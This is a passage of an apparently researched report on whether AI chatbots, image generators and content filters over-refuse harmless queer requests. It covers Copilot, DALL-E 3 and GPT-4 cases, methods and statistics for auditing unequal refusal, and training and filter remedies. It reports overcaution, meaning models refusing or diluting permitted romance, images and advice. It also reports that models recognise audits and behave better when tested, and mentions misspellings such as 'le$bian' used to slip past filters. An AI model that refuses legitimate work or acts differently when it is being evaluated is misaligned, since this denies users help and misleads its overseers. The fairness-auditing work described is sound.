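| Khorramrouz and Levy | Target of a hostile request | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | Strong protection for transgender people, except that GPT-4o showed no significant gender difference; weakest protection for heterosexuals among orientations |
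| Im and colleagues | Target of hate speech that the model had to rewrite politely | Nine models | Not named among the groups with the most false refusals |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Group named in harmless and hateful statements | 21 open models | False refusal rate below 11.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 16.3% for Jewish people; no straight comparison |
| *No for Some, Yes for Others* | Persona whose judgment the model had to predict | 16 open models | About twice as many refusals for transgender personas as for men or women; sexual orientation not tested |
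| Haq and Saldías | User's stated race or nationality, and dialect | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-VL 8B | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | User's politics, age, race, gender and football team | GPT-3.5 | Not tested |
| Tint | Heteronormative language and closeness to queer slang | Seven models | More guarded replies to heteronormative prompts; more negative emotion near queer slang; refusals not counted |

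## Requests for queer stories, romance and images

The prompts in those experiments were mostly statements, survey tasks and sentence fragments, but people also ask chatbots for love stories, poems and pictures. In 2024 Ev Nichols, a neuroscientist and science writer, asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for an image of a queer person. Copilot replied that it needed to "chat about something else". Nichols described this first in the Queer Science Lab newsletter *AI really is erasing queer content* and then in Autostraddle, so the two articles count as one report. She adds that *Nature*'s news team noticed the same problem. She is apparently referring to Sophia Chen's 2024 article in *Nature Computational Science*, which GLAAD's report relies on.

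This evidence is anecdotal. A screenshot can't show how often Copilot refused, or whether it would have drawn "a straight person". There seems to be no published retest, so it is unclear whether Copilot still refuses such requests. Nichols suspects that Microsoft blocked the word "queer" because of its history as a slur. That is plausible, but Copilot may also have treated the request as sexual, or Microsoft may have wanted to avoid publishing stereotyped pictures.

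Nichols was using Copilot with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the refusal more likely came from a filter in Copilot or from Copilot's own language model than from DALL-E 3. Earlier that year, for *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) had given 13 queer artists in the United States access to the same image model through Microsoft's cloud service. DALL-E 3 produced pictures when two of the artists entered the prompt "a queer person", and they made collages of six and 18 of them. The artists complained that the people in the pictures were nearly all young, thin and covered in rainbows.

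### Why a text filter can stop a picture

An image generator works from a written description, so a filter can block a request before there is any picture to judge. In a typical chatbot, the user's message first has to get past any filter on the chat and the chatbot's safety training. The chatbot then passes a description to the image model, where another filter may check the wording. The model then draws the picture, and a last filter can inspect it. A request for "two grandmothers kissing on a porch" could fail because of the word "kissing", even though the picture would be harmless. Copilot's reply didn't mention pictures, which suggests the request was blocked early.

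The artists found signs that DALL-E 3 was checking both prompts and pictures. It rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", which suggests a filter that reacts to particular words. It also sometimes accepted a prompt it had just rejected, which a fixed word list would not do. One artist, who got her painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx on the third try with the same prompt, guessed that the system was checking the finished pictures for nudity. If Copilot was equally inconsistent, Nichols might have got her picture by asking again.

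### What 13 artists ran into

Over five weeks the artists sent DALL-E 3 a total of 2,092 prompts, and its moderation system rejected 401 of them, or 19%. Taylor and colleagues used a regression to find the words most associated with rejection. The top 40 included "erotic", "fetish" and "police", but also "lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female". "Male" was among the 40 words most associated with acceptance. "Queer" and "gay" appeared on neither list.

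The result for "lgbtqia" is weak evidence. The regression had 2,088 words to explain 2,092 prompts, and a word needed to appear in only three prompts to be included. The artists often repeated themselves, and one of them sent about a third of all the prompts. "Banana", "condensed" and "milk" also made the list of rejected words, probably because of a few repeated prompts, and the same could be true of "lgbtqia". Taylor and colleagues warn against treating the analysis as a full audit. Most of the artists were more interested in testing or breaking the models than in ordinary use, so 19% is a poor estimate of what other users would experience.

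The artists also used GPT-4 to write. One, who makes homoerotic art, asked it for love poems and compared the result to the work of a closeted poet from a hundred years ago. When he asked for something more explicit, GPT-4 declined. Another artist asked for a queer love poem and got lines about "hidden love", so she told the model to remove the shame, and then the moral judgment. In her case, GPT-4 toned down the request without refusing it. But neither case includes a similar request for straight poetry, and GPT-4 might have refused to write explicit straight poems too.

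### Straight by default

The artist who wrote the homoerotic poems also gave DALL-E 3 the one-word prompt "intimacy" 24 times. The system rejected five of the attempts, and he found no same-sex couples in the images it produced. An identity term can't have triggered the rejections, because the prompt didn't contain one.

*Gay Times* tried something similar with a newer version of ChatGPT. *AI is making the world straighter* (Ball, 2026) reports that the magazine asked ten times for a happy couple kissing on holiday, and all ten couples appeared to be straight. This is a very small sample. A fair generator that showed a same-sex couple in one picture out of 20 would still produce ten straight couples in a row about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). However, the man also stood on the left in every picture. If his position were random, he would be on the same side in all ten about once in 500 tries.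 ChatGPT was evidently drawing from a very narrow range of images, which may have excluded same-sex couples along with many other things.

Written romance can have the same default. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives the love stories from one system an average score of 0.948 for heterosexual romance and 0.033 for same-sex romance. It is debatable whether 0.033 is too low, since most real couples are also straight. Users can ask for a story about a gay couple, and a default is over-filtering only if the system then refuses.

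### The same love story for three kinds of couple

In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) wrote ten prompts about everyday romance, each in parallel versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3) received all 30 versions and produced 120 texts, one for every combination of model and version, so it seems that no model refused. Lai also found no overt bias, including no "relationship downgrading", which presumably covers turning a couple into close friends.

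This is the most direct evidence on ordinary queer romance, and it counts against the claim that leading models refuse to write it. It can't rule out occasional refusals. If models refused 4% of requests for same-sex stories, they would still have about a 4% chance of writing all 80 without a refusal. Each model wrote only 20 of the stories, so a model with a refusal rate as high as 14% would have about a 5% chance of refusing none.

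The stories did differ by type of couple. Lai calls the usual script for two women an "Emotional Haven", the one for two men "Future Builders", and the one for mixed-gender couples a traditional "Default Template". In a hypothetical example, a prompt about a rainy Sunday might produce a story about two women comforting each other after a hard week, or one about two men planning a house. Either story would be fine by itself, and a reader would notice the pattern only after seeing several. Lai calls this pattern "benevolent stereotyping". The labels come from a qualitative reading of 40 stories per type of couple, so another reader might have grouped the stories differently.

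### Sexual requests

Lai's prompts were about everyday romance, but sexual requests are also common enough to matter. Earlier research cited in *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT* (Leto, Vásquez and colleagues, 2025) found sexual content in 6.3% of a sample of 5,000 ChatGPT prompts.

Leto and colleagues studied about 38,000 user messages from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They kept only English conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had marked as sexual. They deleted ChatGPT's replies because they wanted to know how users write about LGBTQ people. The study therefore provides no evidence on refusals, but it gives an idea of what a chatbot has to respond to.

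The team measured how closely users' words for each group were associated with words for vermin, objects and moral disgust. On average, LGBTQ terms were less associated with vermin and objects than neutral words such as "person". Words for lesbians and transgender people were more associated with moral disgust. But the disgust list includes "slut" and "lewd", which appear in plenty of pornography written without disgust, so this result may partly reflect how explicit the requests were.

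Some requests were plainly fetishistic, such as one for a chapter about lesbians performing for straight men. A different request was for a story about a woman who slowly accepts that she is a lesbian, falls in love and proposes to her girlfriend in a park. Nothing in the quoted passage is explicit, yet OpenAI's moderation service had marked the conversation as sexual. The rest of the conversation may have justified the label, or the word "lesbian" may have triggered it, since moderation services sometimes treat sexual orientation as sexual content. A filter that blocked both requests to protect lesbians from fetishistic content would also deny them love stories like this one.

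### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI has relaxed its written rules on sexual content. The May 2024 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ruled out erotica and anything else unsuitable for a professional setting, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. The February 2025 version prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors. It treated erotica as "sensitive" content, which models could write in appropriate contexts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer.

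ChatGPT has remained more restrictive than this might suggest. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. The company shelved the plan in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that the plan still had no launch date and that the limits on erotic content remained. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, a rival chatbot with looser limits and a "Spicy" mode.

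None of the OpenAI rules described here mentions sexual orientation, so a ban on erotica, as written, applies equally to gay and straight scenes. The models may still apply it unequally. Lai's design could test this with scenes that become gradually more explicit until the model declines, but there seems to be no published study of that kind.

Even equally enforced rules might disadvantage queer people. The artist whose poem GPT-4 declined to make more explicit argued that erotic poetry teaches people what the dominant culture may not. A straight teenager can learn about romance from almost any film. But OpenAI's reasons for caution are not about orientation, and concerns about emotional attachment apply to gay and straight users alike.

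Filtering mistakes could matter most for younger users. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 that restricts romantic as well as sexual chats (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). A 15-year-old boy might ask how to tell another boy that he likes him. If the system restricted this as a romantic or sexual chat but answered a girl who asked the same question about a boy, it would enforce a neutral rule unequally. There is no evidence that it does this, but a filter that confuses sexual orientation with sexual content would be more likely to make this mistake.

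### Answers in a narrow frame

A model can also answer every question and still give a limited picture of queer people. In October 2026 the British publication *QueerAF* put 168 questions about transgender people to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Parsons (2026) reports in *Revealed* that 94% of the 504 responses contained at least one legal or medical term, such as the name of an equality law or a reference to the NHS. The complaint is about how the models framed their answers, which Parsons doesn't describe as refusals, so making a model less likely to refuse would not address it.

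The 94% figure is less striking than it sounds, partly because many of the questions concerned healthcare or policy, which are hard to discuss without medical or legal terms. All three models mentioned biological factors when *QueerAF* asked why some people are transgender, but that is an expected answer to a question about causes. One term was also enough for a response to count. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing one, 94% of 27-sentence answers would include at least one. *QueerAF* makes a stronger complaint that the models used this framing even when a question was about something else, but the overall figure doesn't separate those questions from the rest. There was also no matching set of questions about another group.

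*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) gives a clearer comparison. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to play a character and asked where the character worked. As a man, it talked about career and community goals, but as a queer man, it talked about the parts of the job that related to his identity. The researchers present this as part of a recurring pattern in which LGBTQ characters talk about their gender or sexuality without being asked. A count of refusals would not capture this difference, because the model answered both times.

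## How to audit a model for unequal refusal

None of the studies so far has sent leading chatbots a large set of harmless requests that differ only in whether the people in them are gay or straight. Collecting the replies would be fairly cheap, since a few thousand would be enough to detect a moderate gap. It is harder to choose a fair comparison and to decide which replies count as refusals.

### Writing the pairs

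An auditor has to start by choosing one harm, because false refusals of requests about queer people, worse answers for queer users and weak protection from abuse each need different prompts. To test for false refusals, the auditor needs prompts that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as requests for a wedding toast or a breakup text. At least two people should agree that each prompt meets this standard before the auditor tests a model with it.

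The auditor should also choose the main comparison and the statistical test in advance. An auditor who chooses afterwards from dozens of comparisons can nearly always find a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, chose their main test before sending 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models.

"Write a toast for my brother and his husband" and "Write a toast for my brother and his wife" make a good pair because people write both. "My gay brother" and "my straight brother" are a worse pair, since hardly anyone writes the second. Some requests, like one for a coming-out letter, have no straight version. The closest match may be another difficult disclosure, such as telling religious parents that the writer has left their faith. That match is loose, so the auditor should report those pairs separately.

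An audit also needs several wordings for each identity, because "gay", "queer" and "his husband" may have different effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no difference between groups that remained significant after statistical correction, and the one apparent pattern in its first experiment seemed to come from a single name.

### Compared with whom?

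A straight control is the best choice for testing unequal treatment. A control with no identity, such as "Write a toast for my brother's wedding", measures the effect of mentioning any identity. Used alone, it can mislead, because a model may respond differently whenever users describe themselves, as Gemma did in the experiment by Haq and Saldías. A third control could name another minority, such as a request for a toast at an interfaith wedding. If the model refused those requests as often as the queer ones, the problem would be over-refusal of requests that mention minorities in general, rather than queer people specifically.

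An auditor can send all three versions of a request, as long as one of them is the main comparison. Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests that mention no identity, 5% of those that say "straight" and 5% of those that say "gay". It treats the two orientations equally, but gay users will face the higher refusal rate more often because they have more reason to mention their orientation.

### Running the prompts

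Each version should go into a new conversation. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to compare two applications that differed only in the applicant's race or only in a hobby, the models always called it a tie. A side-by-side test would therefore probably miss bias in a model that treats the same requests differently when they are sent separately.

A model can also refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that small open models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% with their randomness setting at zero and 19.4% at a higher setting. A single run matched the result of repeated runs 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. Running the control prompts twice and comparing the replies also helps, because any mismatches must be due to chance and so show how much noise to expect.

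An audit may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by introducing disparities of known sizes, and the gaps they measured rose and fell with those sizes. For a refusal audit, the auditor could instruct a copy of the model to decline one in 20 requests that mention a same-sex couple, then check whether the audit detects the difference.

### Was it the model or a filter?

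A model usually writes its refusal in sentences, while an outside filter tends to produce an error, an empty reply or the same stock message. These signs aren't conclusive, so a better method is to send the same pairs with the filter on and off. Khorramrouz and Levy did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose programming interface has adjustable safety filters, and the mix of refusals and compliance hardly changed. The refusals in that test therefore came mostly from the model, or from safeguards that users can't switch off. However, the filter's "on" setting blocked only text that it rated very likely to be unsafe, so a stricter setting might have made more difference.

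Many consumer apps have no such switch. If the company has a public moderation API, an outsider can still send it the prompts and replies to see which ones it flags. Results from the model's API may not hold for the company's app, which can have extra instructions and filters, so the two need separate audits.

### What counts as a refusal

A chatbot asked for a wedding toast to a man and his husband might leave out the husband or add a paragraph about differing views on marriage. These are partial refusals, and an audit that counts only replies like "I can't help with that" will miss them. The auditor needs at least three labels (full refusal, partial refusal and answer), with written examples of each.

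The cheapest way to identify refusals is a keyword search. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 stock phrases on 200 replies that two people had labelled. The search wrongly flagged only four answers, so 93% of its flags were correct, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. A language model trained to judge refusals missed only seven but wrongly flagged 13 answers.

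Missed refusals distort an audit most when they are more common for one group. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 queer prompts and 25 straight ones, but often declines the queer prompts with a warm paragraph about support services. A keyword search might find 24 refusals in each group, and the auditor would report no gap.

Judge models make uneven mistakes too. In the survey study by Zahraei and colleagues, the judge treated many long, hedged answers as refusals. Correcting for this cut one Arabic model's extra refusals on sensitive questions from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9, while most other models' results barely changed. The human reviewers checked only replies the judge had labelled as refusals, so they could not tell how many refusals it had missed.

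Partial refusals are especially difficult to classify. Khorramrouz and Levy's classifiers had an F1 score of 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 replies, so better results are possible, at least for classifying whether a model complied.

Using two judges is a useful check, but someone has to settle their disagreements. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them read 50 cases on which their two judges disagreed, and agreed with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those add up to 88, but the total could be no more than 50 if the judges gave different labels in every case. That author may have used broader labels than the judges did, but the check is hard to interpret as published.

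It is safer to have people label a random sample of replies, with equal numbers from the queer and control versions and equal numbers that the judge called refusals and answers. Replacing "husband" and "wife" with "spouse" in the replies before labelling would keep the labellers' views of gay couples from affecting the count.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor sends 500 pairs of prompts to a chatbot. The chatbot refuses 40 of the queer versions (8%) and 25 of the straight control versions (5%). It refuses both versions in 16 pairs.

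| | Refused control version | Answered control version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused queer version | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Answered queer version | 9 | 451 | 460 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The evidence about which group the chatbot treats worse comes from the 33 pairs in which it refused only one version. It refused only the queer version in 24 of these and only the control in 9. The other 467 pairs don't help answer this question because the chatbot treated both versions alike. The 16 pairs in which it refused both, for instance, may all have mentioned alcohol, and the chatbot would have refused them whoever was getting married.

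If identity made no difference, each mismatched pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that 33 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 9:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{33}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{33} \approx 0.014$$

A common approximation gives nearly the same answer. With $b$ and $c$ as the two kinds of mismatch,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|24-9|-1)^2}{33} \approx 5.9$$

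which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015. Either way, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 70 audits.

An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 40 refusals out of 500 with 25 out of 500 would get a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paired test is more powerful because it controls for how difficult each item is, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains.

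The gap in refusal rates is three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2 points. The audit is decent evidence of a gap, but the gap could be trivial or quite serious.

### How small samples and many groups mislead

With only 100 pairs, the same three-point gap might come from five mismatches in one direction and two in the other. The p-value would be 0.45, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was fair. An audit with five or fewer mismatched pairs can't reach the 0.05 threshold even if they all go against queer people.

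Current models refuse so rarely that even 500 pairs may be too few. Suppose a model refuses only the queer version in 2% of pairs, only the control in 1%, and never both. An auditor would need about 2,350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused none of the requests for career advice from eight identity groups, with 30 prompts per group. However, a model that refused 9.5% of one group's requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of 30 prompts.

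Repeating the prompts doesn't add independent pairs to an audit. If the auditor ran all 500 pairs five times and counted them as 2,500, the mismatches might come to 120 in one direction and 45 in the other, with a p-value far below one in a million. But the audit would still contain only 500 different requests. The auditor should combine the five runs, for example by majority vote, and count each pair once. Similarly, 500 pairs made by putting ten names into each of 50 templates are closer to 50 independent pairs than to 500.

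Testing many groups makes an auditor more likely to find a gap that isn't there. If a chatbot treated everyone equally, an auditor who ran 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the auditor in the worked example had tested five groups, the threshold would be 0.01 and the result for queer people would no longer be significant. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

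### What templates miss

GLAAD's complaint about Llama 4 and conversion therapy concerned the second and third prompts in a conversation, so single-message tests would have missed it. Templated prompts also state an identity outright, while people often reveal theirs through slang or a passing detail. A count of refusals would miss differences in tone, such as the varying warmth of the career advice in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*.

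A model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognised openly designed audits nearly every time. Real requests would be harder to recognise as a test. An auditor could take public ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, find harmless ones that mention a husband or girlfriend, and change only that word.

Auditors can only test for problems they think of. At two workshops, the organisation Queer in AI asked queer people what they would look for.

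*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing. Nine teams of about three to five people discussed harms from AI and criticised bias bounties, competitions in which a company invites the public to find bias in its systems. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's 2021 bounty and thought its scoring rules missed common harms to queer people.

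Seven teams raised concerns about systems that misrepresent people's identities, for example by assigning a permanent label that later stops fitting, and four raised concerns about censorship. Participants described writing "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bian" for "lesbian" to get past filters, and one team noted that people who post hate speech disguise their words in the same way. A filter trained to recognize disguised spellings would therefore catch more abuse but also more posts by queer users, and a test that used only standard spelling would not detect this.

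Six teams worried that audits could harm the people who take part. Someone who reports a harm may have to reveal that they are queer, and searching for bias means reading a lot of abuse. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Only two teams at the workshop discussed ownership, so this conclusion is more an argument about power than a workshop finding.

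For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues ran a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer attendees of a 2025 AI conference. Four groups each examined one type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalised ads, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of labelling hateful text. They sorted harms with a scheme first designed for children's online safety, which covers what a system shows or removes, the behaviour it enables, the contacts it creates or cuts off, and the terms its users must accept.

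The group that examined the image filter worried most about who had defined "sexually explicit", because people can't contest a removal if the company doesn't publish its criteria. They also described creators censoring themselves in advance, which no count of removals would include. The group that discussed labelling pointed out that queer workers in hostile countries can't explain why the job distresses them without putting themselves at risk. Participants also recognised that a therapy chatbot, despite its dangers, might be better than nothing for someone with no safe person to talk to. Developers should consider such people before making the chatbot refuse more often.

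Neither workshop measured how any particular model behaves. The participants were conference attendees, many with technical training, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They also didn't compare their method with a technical audit, so they can't say that it finds harms that other methods miss. Still, an auditor who looked only at refusal rates would find it hard to discover the "le$bian" problem or people's fear that an audit could out them.

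### Why companies can't simply check their logs

A company could avoid artificial prompts by comparing its refusals of real requests from queer and straight users, but it would have to know which users are queer. Tomasev and colleagues explain why datasets rarely include this information. The people who design them may not think to ask, privacy law may forbid it, and a leak could expose someone to violence or prosecution. Identities can also change over time, and some may not fit fixed categories.

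Asking for volunteers is safer but produces a skewed sample. According to *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status after the dating app shared this information with analytics firms. A chatbot company that asked users about their orientation might hear mostly from people who are already out and live somewhere safe. Partnership on AI has published guidelines for collecting such data, and warns against reusing it for other purposes or storing it insecurely.

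Guessing people's orientation carries the same surveillance risk as it does in moderation, and it doesn't work very well. Suppose 5% of users are queer and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of both queer and non-queer users. Only about a third of the users it labels queer would actually be queer. If the chatbot's refusal rate were four points higher for queer users, the company would measure a gap of only about 1.3 points.

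Tomasev and colleagues discuss alternatives, including training a model to perform well for whichever group it serves worst, even if nobody knows who belongs to that group. They consider these promising but unfinished.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Paired templates | Whether changing the identity changes a model's refusals | Where the difference came from, or how often real users encounter it |
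| Real text tagged by group | Error rates on the kind of text people actually write, if the labels are reliable | Whether identity caused a difference, since the texts also differ in topic and tone |
| Comparison of training stages | The stage at which a gap appears or grows | Which training examples caused it, or anything about models whose earlier versions are private |
| Community audits | Which harms people experience and care about | How common a harm is, or whether a particular model causes it |

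The methods work best together. If a community group reported that a chatbot refuses prompts containing "le$bian", an auditor could write 500 pairs of harmless prompts, one with that spelling and one with an equally disguised control word, such as "$traight". If the chatbot refused more of the "le$bian" prompts, its developer could run the same pairs on earlier versions of the model to find when the gap appeared.

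## Remedies and what each costs

Developers can reduce over-filtering at every stage, from the training data to the final filter. Most fixes let through some material that the old method blocked, and researchers have tested very few of them on queer content.

### Filtering training data by context

A developer can replace the word list with a classifier that judges whether a passage as a whole is hostile, which could keep a memoir from being removed for quoting a single slur. The benefit depends on the classifier. In the 2026 Common Crawl audit, Dolma's toxicity classifier treated mentions of transgender and cisgender people much more evenly than Shutterstock's word list did, but the guard models also had large gaps.

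Replacing word lists with classifiers may leave more abuse in the data, since Dolma's classifier missed most of the harmful sentences in one of Veloso and colleagues' tests. Classifiers also need much more computing power. A developer could avoid most of that extra computation by running the classifier only on pages that match the word list. For C4, that would have meant checking about 30 million pages instead of 395 million. This would keep harmless pages that contain a listed word, but it would not catch abuse that contains no listed word.

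### Adding harmless examples to safety training

Dixon and colleagues partly repaired a toxicity classifier by adding harmless passages containing identity terms to its training data. A chatbot's safety training could similarly include requests such as "Help me write a toast for my brother and his husband", each paired with a helpful answer. No published study seems to have tested this on queer prompts.

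An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that about 50 training examples can make a model less likely to answer harmless requests containing a particular word. The researchers trained five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. For each version, they chose one word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and used a stock refusal phrase to open the replies to harmful requests containing it, about 51 per version. The replies to the other harmful requests explained the problem without a stock phrase. Each version then answered fewer harmless requests containing its own word than the other four versions did, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The smallest difference amounts to three requests out of 50, but all five were in the same direction.

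If "gay" works like "shoot", a few dozen stock refusals of requests to harass gay people could be enough to make the word trigger refusals. A similar number of harmless examples might weaken that effect, though the experiment did not test this. A developer who added too many could also teach the model to give a friendly answer to any request containing "lesbian". The training data would need to include requests to attack lesbians, paired with refusals, as well as harmless requests such as wedding toasts.

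### Rewriting the refusals

The main experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* kept the harmful requests the same and changed the replies. A typical refusal in safety training data combines a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason. The researchers had a larger model rewrite the 256 refusals in several ways, trained a separate copy of each base model on each set, and compared the results. In this table, "harmless requests" are those in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, and "harmful requests" are those in a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct.

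| Refusals used in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Reason, then stock statement | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

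Small edits produced large gains. Moving the apology to the end raised Llama's answer rate by 21 points. The judge model did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as answers, so politer refusals alone don't explain the improvement.

The refusal of harmless requests seems to come largely from repetition. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless requests, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one raised the rate to 55%. A model that sees the same opening after every harmful request can learn to produce it whenever it sees an alarming word, without learning what made the request harmful.

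If the training data includes a request for a message threatening to out a gay colleague, a stock refusal doesn't show which part of the request was wrong. A reply that begins "Threatening to reveal someone's sexuality is a form of blackmail" identifies the threat as the problem. That should make the model less likely to associate the word "gay" with refusal, but the published comparisons don't report results for queer content separately.

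Mistral answered slightly more harmful requests, going from none to 8% on MaliciousInstruct and from 1% to 6% on a second set. On four tests that use tricks to get around a model's safety training, the reason-only models did about as well as those trained on ordinary refusals. The paper does not report whether any of the models became more likely to write anti-gay abuse, the harm that would matter most to queer users.

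Operators who can't retrain a model can try a similar fix in the prompt. The researchers gave an untuned Llama model a prompt containing two example replies to harmful requests. Removing the stock statements from those examples raised the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 52% to 81%, but it also answered slightly more harmful requests. The researchers tested only small models, none with more than 80 billion parameters.

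### Answering the safe part of a request

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training mostly taught models which requests to answer and which to decline. In safe-completion training, the reward is based on the reply, which should be as helpful as possible within OpenAI's policies. If a student asks how to get back at a classmate who outed him, the model could decline to help with revenge but explain how to report what happened and whom to talk to.

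OpenAI designed safe completions to reduce outright refusals, according to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), who work on free expression at a Vanderbilt University think tank. The available results for GPT-5 are encouraging, as it refused sensitive survey questions no more often than benign ones and wrote all the everyday same-sex love stories requested in Lai's test. But neither study can separate the effect of safe completions from the rest of GPT-5's training, and there seems to be no published test of the method on matched queer and straight requests.

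Partial answers also make unequal treatment harder to detect. A model might never refuse to write a love scene, but stop at the first kiss if both characters are men and at the bedroom door if one is a woman. Its refusal rate would be zero in both cases, so an auditor would have to compare where the scenes end.

### Limits on false refusals

Developers now publish false refusal rates for some of their models. Anthropic reports rates under 0.5% for Claude Opus 5. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quote Meta's claim that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Publishing a rate does not commit a company to staying below it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want developers to say which topics they test and how they weigh the trade-offs.

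A model that rarely refuses can still give bad answers. Llama 4 is also the model that suggested conversion therapy in a conversation with GLAAD, which connects the answer to Meta's stated aim of having the model present both sides of contentious issues. A single conversation can't show that the effort to reduce refusals caused the answer, and a model can refuse rarely and still be accurate. But if a developer's target covers only refusals, any reply counts as a success, so the developer also needs to check the accuracy of the additional answers.

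Setting a maximum refusal rate for each group would take little work. To be 95% confident that a model refuses fewer than 0.5% of harmless requests about queer people, a developer needs to test about 600 varied requests and see no refusals, because $0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$. Writing a few hundred good prompts might take a small team a week or two.

### Strict and lenient cut-offs

The final filter involves the clearest trade-off. In this invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts on queer topics, 9,000 harmless and 1,000 abusive. Its classifier scores each post from 0 to 1. The strict setting removes posts that score above 0.5, and the lenient setting removes only those above 0.8.

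| Filter | Harmless posts lost | Abusive posts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 1,350 | 100 |
| Lenient cut-off | 180 | 400 |
| Better classifier | 180 | 100 |

Moving from strict to lenient saves 1,170 harmless posts and lets through 300 more abusive ones. If $w$ is the number of lost harmless posts that would be as bad as one missed abusive post, the two settings are equally good when

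$$1350 + 100w = 180 + 400w$$

which gives $w = 3.9$. An operator who thinks that missing one abusive post is worse than losing four harmless ones should choose the strict setting.

The answer also depends on how much abuse there is. On a quiet support forum, perhaps only 100 of the 10,000 posts would be abusive. With the same error rates, the strict setting would catch 30 more abusive posts than the lenient one but remove 1,287 more harmless posts, or about 43 for each extra abusive post it caught. A cut-off that works well for comments under a newspaper article about a Pride march could remove too many harmless posts from the forum.

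Strict and lenient filters both have drawbacks for queer people, who write many of the harmless posts that a strict filter removes and are the targets of the abuse that a lenient filter misses.

The better classifier in the table avoids the trade-off because it lowers the scores of harmless posts but not of abusive ones. This is possible when the text contains enough information to distinguish the two and the old classifier failed to use it. For example, a classifier that confuses a wedding announcement with a threat because both contain "gay" can improve with more training examples. Using raters who know the community's slang, or putting clear definitions in a moderator's prompt, can sometimes help in the same way. But no classifier can determine from the words alone whether a drag performer or a hostile security guard wrote them.

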